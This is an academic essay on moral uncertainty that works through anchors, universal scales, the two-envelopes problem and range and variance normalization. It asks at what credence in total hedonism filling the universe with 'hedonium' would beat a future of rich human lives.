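The list theorist who attributes a tenth of a good life's value to pleasure may think that pleasure counts only alongside other goods, in which case hedonium is worthless on her view. If she then becomes a hedonist, she could keep the value of a good life fixed and change her view only of what makes it good. In that case w is 1 and the threshold is 0.1 percent. She could instead keep the value of pleasure fixed and conclude that the other goods never mattered. A good life then has a tenth of the value she used to attribute to it, so w is 10 and the threshold is about 1 percent.

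She might be able to tell which change she has made by thinking about something other than well-being. Suppose she would once have broken a solemn promise to save one life. If she would now break it only to save ten, hedonism has lowered the value she places on lives. This test works only if promises still matter to her in their own right, which they don't for a strict total hedonist.

The two figures correspond to two anchors. An anchor has the same value on both theories, so we can measure everything else against it. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli proposed finding anchors by looking for points of agreement between the theories. In Sepielli's version, we find three options whose differences in value have the same ratio on both theories, then assume that each difference is also the same size on both.

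MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's proposal leads to contradictions, using utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Suppose we can save two people, each of whom has lived 16 years and would live another nine. Both theories hold that saving both is twice as good as saving one. Saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and, if the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, 1 on prioritarianism (√25 − √16). The proposal therefore makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. But if the two people have already lived 64 years, saving one is worth about 0.54 on prioritarianism, and the same method makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal.

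The idea of an ordinary good life has the same difficulty. Suppose Ann's life contains 1 unit of pleasure and 9 units of other goods, and Bob's contains 2 of pleasure and 8 of other goods. The list theorist values both lives at 10, while the hedonist values Bob's at twice Ann's. If the rich-lives future is made up of lives like Ann's, the threshold is 0.1 percent when Ann's life is the anchor, and 0.2 percent, with w equal to 2, when Bob's is. A factor of two may not matter much, but people's lives differ in pleasantness by more than that, so "an ordinary good life" needs a more exact description before it can serve as an anchor.

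Tarsney instead looks for shared content, meaning a kind of good that both theories value for the same reasons. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. He calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value. If p is her credence in hedonism, her expected value for an option is its hedons plus (1 − p) times its aesthetons.

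Tarsney's method works best for someone like Clara, who adds up the goods and, with k at 1,000, would probably favour hedonium on both theories. If hedonium is worthless on the rival theory, the two theories agree only about the value of pleasure within a life that contains other goods. If that value anchors the comparison, the threshold depends on how much of a good life's value comes from pleasure on the rival theory.

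| Share of a good life's value that comes from pleasure, on the rival theory | w | Break-even credence when k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.1% |

Someone who thinks pleasure is a trivial part of a good life can therefore resist the argument for hedonium even with a credence of several percent in hedonism, but few people hold that view.

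If pleasure has no value in itself on the rival theory, this anchor is not available, but a third theory may link the two. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but is sure how he would weigh them against each other if both did. It seems reasonable for him to use the same rate to compare a theory on which only pleasure matters with one on which only accomplishment does. If Abel thinks the accomplishments in a rich life are worth nine times as much as its pleasures, w is 9 and the threshold is about 0.9 percent.

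These links can conflict. Suppose someone has credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that people should assume a good keeps its value unless they have some belief that explains why it changes. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what the sceptic denies, that people ought to have any beliefs of this kind.

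Tarsney also recognizes that agreement about pleasure can be superficial. Someone might think that hedonism is true only if there are objective moral facts, and that otherwise morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value, including friendship and knowledge. Pleasure has value in both cases, but this person has no obvious reason to think it has the same amount in each. Both anchors are therefore doubtful for people who hold this view. Many people may be attracted to hedonism in this way, because pleasure seems evidently good when we experience it, while the goodness of other things seems to depend on our caring about them.

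How a person came to be uncertain also affects whether she can compare stakes between theories. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) contrasts two people who are unsure whether it is permissible to eat fish. Extani is torn between the published theories of two philosophers and has no basis for comparing their units. Inti is torn between her own intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she values eating the fish at −6 in the same unit, while her disappointment at missing it is still −1. With equal credence in each hypothesis, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it −2.5, so she should avoid it. Her comparison is justified because she used the same unit when she built both hypotheses.

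If Aboodi is right, someone who reads a book by a hedonist and another by a pluralist, and finds both partly convincing, may have no way to determine w. Someone who wonders whether her own friendships matter apart from the pleasure they bring is in a better position, because she can hold the value of an afternoon's pleasure fixed and ask how much the friendship adds. She doesn't need intuitions about galaxies full of hedonium, since k comes from hedonism itself.

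### A universal scale

Anchors help us estimate w, but they do not explain what would make an estimate correct. MacAskill and colleagues answer this with an analogy to mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about relations, such as one object being heavier than another, so a world in which everything had twice the mass would be no different from ours. Others, including Brent Mundy, hold that each object has its own mass and that these relations follow from it, so the doubled world would be different. MacAskill and colleagues take this second view of choiceworthiness. On their account, each option would have some amount of choiceworthiness if hedonism were true and some amount if the rival were true, and we can compare these amounts just as we can compare an object's mass on two physical theories.

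This universal scale gives w a correct value. It also makes a theory with all its values multiplied by ten a different theory, although people certain of either would act the same way. To compare hedonism with its rival, we then have to ask which version of each deserves most credence. MacAskill and colleagues think we should answer this as we answer other ethical questions, by consulting intuitions and arguments and changing our beliefs no more than the arguments require. Someone persuaded that friendship was only ever valuable as a source of pleasure has reason to adopt the version of hedonism on which a good life keeps its value, so w is 1. Someone persuaded that friendship has no value at all has reason to keep the value of pleasure fixed, so w is 10. Neither has reason to adopt a version on which a good life is worth a million times as much as before.

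Using the universal scale requires believing in moral properties that come in absolute amounts, which many philosophers will not accept. The scale also does little to help a person who doesn't know why she finds hedonism plausible.

### Comparisons through choices under uncertainty

Jacob Ross also suggested inferring how stakes compare between theories from judgments about what it is rational to do. If someone has 10 percent credence in one theory and 90 percent in another, and ought to do what the less likely theory favours, then at least nine times as much must be at stake on that theory as on the other. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation. On their view, we think the person ought to follow the less likely theory because we already see that more is at stake on it.

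Another problem with this method is that people can always adjust w to fit the verdict on hedonium they already hold. Suppose someone is sure that nobody with 5 percent credence in total hedonism should build hedonium. With k at 1,000, she has to set w to at least about 53. A defender of hedonium can just as easily set w lower. Hedden concludes that, without a principled way to compare theories, MEC can at best take us from some judgments about choice under moral uncertainty to further judgments of the same kind.

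Even so, that could be useful if the initial judgments concern familiar choices. Riedener provides the formal basis by proving that a ranking of options under uncertainty about which theory of value is true must follow expected value if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and a Pareto condition. The Pareto condition says roughly that if one option is at least as good as another on every theory in which a person has credence, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better on any of them. For Riedener, how two theories compare consists in how they weigh against each other in this ranking.

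Suppose someone has equal credence in hedonism and in a theory on which only achievement matters. She can give a friend either an afternoon of pleasure with nothing achieved or an afternoon of good work with no pleasure, and she judges the two gifts equally good. The afternoon of pleasure then has the same value on hedonism as the afternoon of work has on the other theory. If a rich life contains 1,000 such afternoons of pleasure and 5,000 of work, w is 5 and the threshold for hedonium is about 0.5 percent. She judged only two afternoons, so she has not assumed the answer about galaxies. But she must accept that the conditions hold for galaxies as well as for afternoons, which someone who distrusts expected value at enormous stakes will deny.

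Riedener distinguishes two explanations of how theories can be compared. On what he calls absolutism, each theory includes claims about how much value there is on a common scale. On comparativism, a theory is just a ranking of options and gambles, and separate principles determine how theories compare. He argues that comparativism does not rule out comparisons. He has also defended a constructivist version of this idea, on which careful reasoning about what to do when we are uncertain determines how theories compare, rather than discovering a fact that already held. Constructivism avoids the strange properties that a universal scale requires. But two people who reason equally carefully about hedonism might settle on different values of w, and it is then hard to say that either is mistaken.

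Riedener also thinks we may be unable to compare some plausible theories precisely. Perhaps we can say only that w is between 1 and 10. If k is 1,000, hedonium would be better for someone with more than about 1 percent credence in total hedonism, and the rich-lives future would be better for someone with less than 0.1 percent. For someone with 0.5 percent, neither would be better.

### The two-envelopes problem

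People can also choose a unit without noticing, which creates a problem like the puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one envelope might reason that the other is equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much, an average of 1.25 times as much, so she should swap. After swapping, she could reason the same way and swap back.

Brian Tomasik's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay he began in 2013 for Reducing Suffering, applies the puzzle to moral weights. Suppose that we can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and that we have equal credence in counting all animals equally and in weighting them by neurons. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so we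 should help the elephants. If helping the two elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should help the human.

In 2018, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky described the same problem for donors choosing between humans and chickens. Suppose there is an even chance that a chicken matters 1 percent as much as a human and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the unit is a human, a chicken is worth 0.5 percent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If the unit is a chicken, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so helping the humans is better. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to use the human as the unit, but it troubled him that he had no clear principle for choosing it.

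Suppose that, on hedonism, hedonium is 1,000 times as good as the rich-lives future, that on the rival theory the rich-lives future is 1,000 times as good as hedonium, and that the chooser has equal credence in each theory. If the rich-lives future is worth one unit on both theories, the expected value of hedonium is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 500 units. If hedonium is instead worth one unit on both, the expected value of the rich-lives future is about 500 units. The choice of unit therefore determines which option has the higher expected value. It also changes the credence in hedonism above which hedonium is the better choice, from about 0.1 percent on the first scale to about 99.9 percent on the second. The second scale makes the rich-lives future a million times as valuable on the rival theory as on hedonism.

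Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved only when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose that only pleasure matters, that we know how much pleasure a human has, and that two elephants are equally likely to have half as much or twice as much. If the human is worth 1, the elephants are worth 1.25 on average, and there is no paradox. A convinced hedonist who thinks k is equally likely to be 10 or 1,990 can likewise use the average of 1,000, because both values are measured in units of the same ordinary pleasure. When the uncertainty is moral, Tomasik argues, we could multiply one theory's values by 1,000 without changing any of its recommendations. In his example, that would make helping the human worth 500.5 and helping the elephants 251. He concludes that no choice of scale is correct, and prefers to let competing moral views bargain over resources.

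Still, there are reasons to prefer some units to others. We understand what it is for something to be good for someone through our own experience of pleasure, pain, friendship and work. People have replied to Karnofsky that we should therefore measure animals' welfare against our own, since we know what our own suffering is like and are unsure how far other animals share it. Similarly, people know ordinary pleasures and good lives from the inside, and nobody has experienced hedonium, which favours a unit taken from ordinary lives. The way each theory arrives at its ratio also favours this unit. On hedonism, hedonium is 1,000 times as good because it contains 1,000 times as much of something the chooser already knows. On the rival theory, hedonium has little value because pleasure on its own counts for little. Finding more of a known good raises the stakes, but deciding that hedonium is nearly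 worthless is no reason to think that ordinary lives are worth more.

Hedonium also makes a poor unit because the result depends heavily on how little hedonium is worth on the rival theory. If it were worth a billionth as much as the rich-lives future, rather than a thousandth, the rich-lives future would count for a million times as much in the calculation. If hedonium were worth nothing, the calculation would involve dividing by zero.

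These considerations rule out the 99.9 percent threshold but leave open the choice between anchoring on a whole life and anchoring on a unit of pleasure. Suppose someone finds the two anchors equally plausible, so that w is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The break-even credence is about 0.18 percent if she fixes the value of a good life on the rival theory and lets the value of pleasure on hedonism vary, and about 0.55 percent if she does the reverse. A lifelong pluralist, who is confident about how much good lives matter and unsure only what hedonism would imply, has reason to use the lower figure. Someone who is sure how much pleasure matters, but unsure how much the other goods would add, has reason to use the higher one.

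## Giving each theory an equal say by normalization

People who have no anchor they trust and don't believe in a universal scale can still compare hedonium with rich lives by normalizing the theories. Normalization rescales the theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. It uses only the pattern of scores that each theory assigns to the options, so it requires no view about how much pleasure is worth compared with friendship.

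Ted Lockhart made the best-known early proposal in his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, we rescale each theory's scores for the options in a choice so that every theory has the same maximum and the same minimum. If a theory ranks all the options as equal, they all get the maximum score.

Suppose the options are hedonium, the rich-lives future and extinction. The scores, like all the figures for hedonium below, are illustrations.

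| Option | Total hedonism | Rescaled | Rival theory | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rich lives | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With credence p in total hedonism, hedonium now scores p and the rich-lives future scores 0.001p + (1 − p). Hedonium wins only if p is above about 50.03 percent, compared with 0.1 percent when the rich-lives future was worth 1 on both theories. Lockhart's principle in effect sets w, the value of the rich-lives future on the rival theory in hedonist units, to 1,000, which is the value of k. If k were a million, w would be a million too, and the threshold would still be about 50 percent. The chooser therefore follows whichever theory she finds more likely, however much better hedonium is on total hedonism.

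Lockhart's rescaling uses only the options in one choice, so the exchange rate between two theories can change from one choice to the next. Andrew Sepielli considered using the best and worst of all possible options, which would fix a single rate. But he pointed out that many theories have no best possible option. Total hedonism is one of them, because a universe with more hedonium would always be better.

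In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) instead proposed equalizing the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The method has four steps.

1. For each theory, find the mean score of the options.
2. Subtract the mean from each score, square the results and average them. This average is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation.
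3. Divide all the theory's scores by its standard deviation, so that every theory has a variance of 1. If a theory ranks all options as equal, leave it alone, because it favours none of them and the division would be by zero.
4. Apply MEC to the new scores.

On total hedonism, the three futures have a mean value of about 334 and a standard deviation of about 471. On the rival theory, the mean is a third and the standard deviation is about 0.471. Once we divide each theory's values by its standard deviation, hedonium beats the rich-lives future by 2.120 on hedonism and loses to it by 2.121 on the rival theory. The threshold is therefore about 50.01 percent, almost the same as under Lockhart's principle.

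### Why variance rather than range

Normalization is meant to satisfy what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. Someone might be 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and give the rest of her credence to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If she assumes that both theories value a saved life equally, she should refuse to lie even to save billions of people. The principle is meant to prevent a theory she thinks is almost certainly false from determining nearly everything she does.

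Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice of range was arbitrary, since one could instead equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had raised a similar doubt about comparing people's preferences, and his alternative amounts to equalizing the gap between the average option and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some of these methods don't give theories an equal say. One theory might rate most options about equally good and a few terrible, while another is its exact mirror image, with a few wonderful options. It would be odd to give either theory more weight, but the best-to-average method gives more to the first, and the average-to-worst method gives more to the second.

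Equalizing ranges treats those two theories alike but fails in another way. Suppose someone has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a version of utilitarianism on which value can never rise above ten billion happy lives or fall below ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If she equalizes the ranges across all possible options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 percent. This happens because the ban puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other, while most choices on the utilitarian view involve only a tiny part of its range. Equalizing variance reduces the ban's advantage because it takes account of all the options, not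 just the best and worst.

They also offer two more formal arguments. The first measures a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores, because a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on a decision. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph whose axes are the scores of the two options, and the equal scores form a diagonal line. For a given number of options, the ordinary straight-line distance to that line is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving theories equal influence means giving them equal variance. But other measures of distance support other methods. If only the largest single difference counts, the result is range normalization. If we add up the absolute differences, we should equalize the average distance from the median option. The authors prefer straight-line distance because it treats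 all directions alike, but they admit that it is not obviously the correct measure.

Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote will decide an election. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided between theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. Under some assumptions about this ignorance, the expected choiceworthiness of the decision, measured by that theory's own scores, rises by the same amount for every theory only if we normalize by variance. If we consider only how often the extra credence changes the decision, the argument supports equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. Variance is the only method that both arguments support, and the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best one.

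Someone might reply that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If less is at stake on one theory than on another, representing it that way isn't unfair. The authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it matters more as a way to restrain theories with very high stakes, or to reach a decision when there is no true comparison.

### Counting the options

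The threshold of 50 percent for hedonium depends on the chooser having exactly three options. Suppose there are seven more futures that score 1 on both theories, such as rich-lives futures with different languages and forms of government. The standard deviation is now about 300 on hedonism and 0.4 on the rival theory, which makes w about 749 and the threshold about 43 percent. Adding more such futures would lower the threshold towards 41 percent. If the seven additions were instead minor variations on hedonium, the threshold would be about 57 percent. Range normalization gives 50.03 percent in every case, because none of the additions changes the best or worst score.

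It's hard to believe that a person's reasons for building hedonium could depend on how many languages she can imagine for the alternative. MacAskill and colleagues respond to this problem by giving every option a weight, called a measure. When we divide one option into two, we split its weight between them, and the variance stays the same. If the eight rich-lives futures share the original one's third of the total weight, the threshold goes back to 50 percent. A measure also makes the variance well defined when there are infinitely many options, and it gives a variance to many theories without a best or worst option, as long as extreme scores are rare enough.

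This solves the problem when one option is described in two ways, but it leaves open how much weight to give a new option. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that adding an option with its own weight can still change the verdict, even if it is exactly as good as an existing option on every theory.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is more sympathetic to range for this reason. It found that no method was better in every way, and that range, the simplest, had the best formal properties. Its main concern about variance involves plans that say what to do in every situation a person might face. Suppose a situation could arise in two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a distant star. Distinguishing between them changes the variance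 of the plans and so can change the exchange rate between theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can avoid this by calculating the variance for each situation separately and then averaging, because two versions with half the probability each together contribute as much to the average as the original situation did.

### One choice or every possible choice

Averaging over situations already departs from Lockhart, who rescaled the theories separately for each choice. Philosophers call his approach narrow. The broad alternative uses one exchange rate for all the choices a person might face. The two approaches can lead to completely different conclusions about hedonium.

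Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every narrow method leads to circular choices for some sets of credences. They use the fact that, when there are only two options, a narrow method can take from a theory only which one ranks higher. For example, someone might have 40 percent credence in total hedonism, which ranks hedonium first, rich lives second and extinction last. She has 30 percent in a theory that ranks rich lives first, extinction second and hedonium last, because it treats hedonium as positively bad. Her remaining 30 percent is in a theory concerned mainly with suffering, which ranks extinction first, painless hedonium second and rich lives last.

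If she can choose between only two options at a time, she should choose hedonium over rich lives (with 70 percent of her credence behind it), rich lives over extinction (70 percent), and extinction over hedonium (60 percent). The future she ends up with could then depend on the order of the choices.

Gustafsson raises a different problem. In his example, a person divides her credence equally between two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent, but not which one. If the paper supports the first theory, she will have a bold option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other. If it supports the second, the bold option will be worth 1 on the first and 5 on the second. In either case she will also have a compromise option worth 4 on both. A narrow method gives the two theories equal stakes in each choice, so under it she should take the bold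 option, which is better on the theory she then finds more likely.

But if the first theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the paper will support it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas always taking the compromise is worth 4. The same calculation applies to the second theory. The method therefore requires her to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory she takes seriously, and we can see this without comparing the theories. The problem also affects My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson had defended with Torpman. He argues that no approach can avoid the problem without comparing theories, unless it lets what a person should do depend on options that are no longer available.

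A defender of normalization can accept that condition and adopt the broad approach. The two theories' scores have the same spread across both possible choices taken together, so the exchange rate is one to one and she should take the compromise. The broad approach also lets some choices, such as whether to tell a lie, matter more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

For hedonium, however, broad normalization may restore most of the stakes that narrow normalization removes. On the version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, we average the variance over all the choices a person might face, weighting each choice by its probability under her fundamental prior, the probability distribution she would start from before any evidence. Suppose this prior gives the choice between hedonium, rich lives and extinction a probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise she will choose between rich lives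 and extinction, which score 1 and 0 on both theories. The break-even credence is then about 2.9 percent. If the three-way choice has a probability of 1 in a million, it is about 0.14 percent. Hedonism has most of its influence in the rare choice where its stakes are enormous, so the theories can have an equal say overall while hedonism dominates the decision about the galaxies.

Anyone who rejects hedonium because they think each theory deserves an equal say therefore needs to defend the narrow approach. MacAskill and colleagues prefer it in their book, though they are not confident. Their main practical reason is that nobody could know where an option falls among all possible options. In the article, MacAskill, Ord and Cotton-Barratt take the opposite side. They answer that they aim to say which choice is correct, and that what people should do in practice is a separate question.

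The broad approach also depends heavily on the prior. Here, changing the prior by a factor of 1,000 moves the threshold from 0.14 to 2.9 percent. Gustafsson finds it implausible that a conscientious choice now should depend on someone's past priors, and cites Pivato's complaint that the measure has no independent justification. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that using a person's current beliefs instead would be worse, since the exchange rate would change as she learned things and she could foresee regretting her choices. That is a good reason to want a fixed measure, but it doesn't identify the right one.

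### Three utilitarian theories and the size of the universe

The choice of method matters even when the theories are closely related. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared three versions of utilitarianism, with a third of the credence in each. One sets no limits on value, one sets both an upper and a lower limit, and one sets only an upper limit. The best feasible future scores 1 on all three and extinction scores 0. A happy, free society confined to our solar system, which they call common-sense utopia, scores 0.8 on the two theories with an upper limit and about 0.0001 on the unlimited one. The worst feasible future scores −10,000 on the theory with only an upper limit and −1 on the other two.

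They then considered two options. The safety-focused option has a 5 percent chance of a near-best future, a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Each method assumes that some quantity is equally large on all three theories, and the results differ widely. The results for the two methods that start from the worst future were calculated for this report from their scores, treating the near-best future as the best one and dystopia as the worst.

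| What the method treats as equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | Safety wins easily, and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction |
| Gap between the worst and best futures (range) | Upside wins narrowly |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | Upside wins |
| Variance | Safety wins very narrowly |
| Whatever each pair of similar theories seems to agree on | Upside wins easily |

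The last method compares the theories in two stages. Suffering seems equally bad on the unlimited theory and the one with only an upper limit, since disvalue grows without limit on both. Good futures seem equally good on the two theories with an upper limit. Combining these comparisons puts all three theories on one scale, on which the unlimited theory has the most at stake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the methods that equalize a gap between two feasible futures, because the size of that gap depends on how much of the universe we can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that this amount was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Someone using one of these methods would then have had to give the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its former weight in choices between options of known size, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. They think variance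 normalization looks more plausible. One of their main arguments for it is that it doesn't make the stakes generally higher on any one theory than on the others.

Discovering more galaxies would not change hedonism's weight against a rival that is also linear, since the range would grow by the same factor on both, but a discovery about hedonium would. Suppose someone equalizes the range between extinction and the best feasible future, and engineers find that k is a million rather than 1,000. The hedonistic value of an ordinary pleasure then counts for a thousandth of what it did before when she weighs it against, say, helping a friend learn the piano. It makes no sense for news about a distant technology to change how she should spend an evening.

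### Losing sensitivity to stakes

Baker thinks that normalization of any kind is the wrong way to stop theories with extreme stakes from taking over. He imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's view that well-off people must give up a great deal to help strangers in need. The other is Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on *The Big Lebowski*, which mainly teaches that life is short and people should take it easy. Surely she should devote much more of her time and money to helping strangers than to bowling and drinking white Russians. But if each outlook has an equal say, Dudeism influences her life as much as Singer's view does.

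The broad approach offers little help here, because for a Dudeist almost nothing matters much in any choice, and the rescaling inflates those small differences everywhere. Strangely, if someone thinks bowling is even slightly better than charity, the method also magnifies that view until it has full influence, but if she decides they are exactly equal, her view has none.

A better reply is that normalization should not override the comparison of stakes in Baker's case. We know that one outlook makes urgent demands and the other makes almost none, and MacAskill and colleagues defend equal say only where there is no fact about how the stakes compare. Baker's objection does count against using equal say to restrain high-stakes theories, a use that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest, because it means ignoring differences in stakes that one believes are real.

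The same distinction applies to hedonium. Someone who used to think friendship mattered only as a source of pleasure, and is now unsure, can compare the value of a good life on the two theories. She has no more reason to discard that comparison than to treat Singer and the Dude as equals, even if discarding it would raise her threshold from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Equal say is more appropriate for someone like Aboodi's Extani, who is torn between published theories whose units she can't compare. But Extani has to decide which futures to count as options, and whether to normalize within this choice or across all the choices she might have faced.

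## Multiplying the probabilities that hedonium needs

The thresholds so far assume that hedonium would feel as good as its designers intended. But someone who favours hedonium relies on claims about consciousness and engineering as well as morality. For hedonium to be k times as good as the rich-lives future, five conditions have to hold.

1. Hedonism is true.
2. Value adds up across experiences without limit, so that each new galaxy of bliss is worth as much as the last.
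3. The kind of pleasure that the design produces is the kind that counts. A follower of Mill might deny this of bliss without memory or thought.
4. A theory of consciousness is true on which the design is conscious.
5. The design produces intense pleasure, rather than nothing, something faint, or pain.

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all five hold:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

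Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. The first three factors multiply to p, the chooser's credence in the moral theory that ranks hedonium first. The last two multiply to q, the probability, given that theory, that the finished product is conscious and feels the intended pleasure. The compounded credence, p × q, is the probability that all five conditions hold.

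Suppose the moral conditions have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, so p is 0.1. Suppose also that there is a 0.3 chance that the right theory of consciousness implies that the design is conscious, and a 0.2 chance that the design works if so, so q is 0.06. The compounded credence, pq, is then 0.006. These numbers and the others for hedonium below are stipulated.

### A false theory and an empty design

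Hedonium can fail to be worth k in several ways.

| What is true | Probability | Value of hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| The moral theory is false | 0.9 | 0, on the rival theory |
| The moral theory is true, but the design is not conscious | 0.07 | 0, on total hedonism |
| The moral theory is true and the design is conscious, but it feels no pleasure | 0.024 | 0, on total hedonism |
| All five conditions hold | 0.006 | k, on total hedonism |

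If total hedonism is false, the chooser has to use another theory's values, so she needs a common scale. She doesn't need one if total hedonism is true but the design produces no feeling, because a galaxy of unfeeling hardware is worth 0 on that theory itself. Someone certain of total hedonism would still face this second risk and could handle it with ordinary expected value, as a doctor does with a drug that may not work. With k at 1,000 and q at 0.06, she would value the attempt at 60 and the rich-lives future at 1.

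MacAskill and colleagues set aside uncertainty about facts in their book to keep things simple. MichaelA's forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* (2020) explains how to combine it with moral uncertainty. For each action, the method multiplies the probability that the action leads to an outcome, the credence in a moral theory, and the choiceworthiness of the outcome on that theory. It then adds up these products across every possible outcome and theory.

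In the post's example, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 25 percent credence in a theory on which fish suffering counts a tenth as much as human suffering, and 75 percent in one on which it counts for nothing. Harming fish is worth −100 on the first theory, and a meal he enjoys a lot is worth 10 on both. He thinks the fish curry has an 80 percent chance of harming fish and a 95 percent chance of being a meal he enjoys a lot, so it scores −20 + 9.5 = −10.5. The tofu curry's chances are 10 percent and 50 percent, so it scores −2.5 + 5 = 2.5, and he should buy the tofu curry.

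The same method applies to hedonium. If the rich-lives future is worth 1 on both theories, and hedonium is worth 0 on the rival theory and 0 if the design fails, then:

Expected choiceworthiness of hedonium = p × q × k

Expected choiceworthiness of the rich-lives future = 1

Hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness when p × q × k is greater than 1. With a compounded credence of 0.006, k must exceed about 167. If the design were sure to work, k would only have to exceed 10. Whether anyone should act on a probability as small as 0.006 is a further question about expected value itself.

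Doubt about the design effectively reduces k to qk. Let w again be the value of the rich-lives future on the rival theory, in hedonist units. Hedonium then wins when p is greater than w/(qk − 1 + w). With k at 1,000 and q at 0.06, the break-even credence is about 1.7 percent if w is 1 and about 14.5 percent if w is 10. A chooser with 10 percent credence in the moral theory should therefore favour hedonium if w is 1 and rich lives if w is 10. If the design were sure to work, she should favour hedonium in both cases, so doubts about consciousness make it more important to choose the right scale.

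It can be unclear whether a doubt is moral or factual. Someone who doubts the value of a mind lasting a thousandth of a second may suspect that it can't enjoy anything, or may think its enjoyment doesn't matter. MichaelA suggests that people rarely need to settle this as long as they divide the question sensibly, and that mostly holds here. Moving condition 3 from p to q changes p to 0.125 and q to 0.048, but their product is still 0.006. With w at 10, the rich-lives future scores 8.9 instead of 9.1, and with k at 1,000, hedonium scores 6 either way.

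The distinction matters much more for people who normalize. MichaelA considered two procedures, one that normalizes the scores of outcomes before bringing in their probabilities, and one that normalizes each action's expected score. Suppose we use Lockhart's range method, with k at 1,000 and q at 0.06. If we normalize outcomes, hedonium needs a moral credence above about 94 percent, because the chance that the design fails still counts against it. If we normalize expected scores, the threshold is about 50.4 percent, because the rescaling cancels almost all of the discount for possible failure. It would be strange if a 94 percent chance of filling the universe with unfeeling machinery made almost no difference, which is a reason to prefer normalizing outcomes.

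All of this assumes that a hedonist should be neutral about risk. Ittay Nissan-Rozen has argued that nobody can plausibly take both moral and factual uncertainty into account. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument depends on a dominance principle, which people have no reason to accept if they are unsure how risk-averse morality requires them to be. Their reply seems right, but it leaves room for a hedonist who ranks outcomes by total pleasure and still thinks it wrong to fill the galaxies with a design that will probably feel nothing.

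### Faint pleasure and pain

A design could partly succeed. Suppose that, if it is conscious, it has a 0.2 chance of producing the intended pleasure, a 0.3 chance of producing a tenth as much, and otherwise feels neither pleasure nor pain. The weaker pleasure adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the 0.2, and using 0.23 lowers the required k from 167 to about 145.

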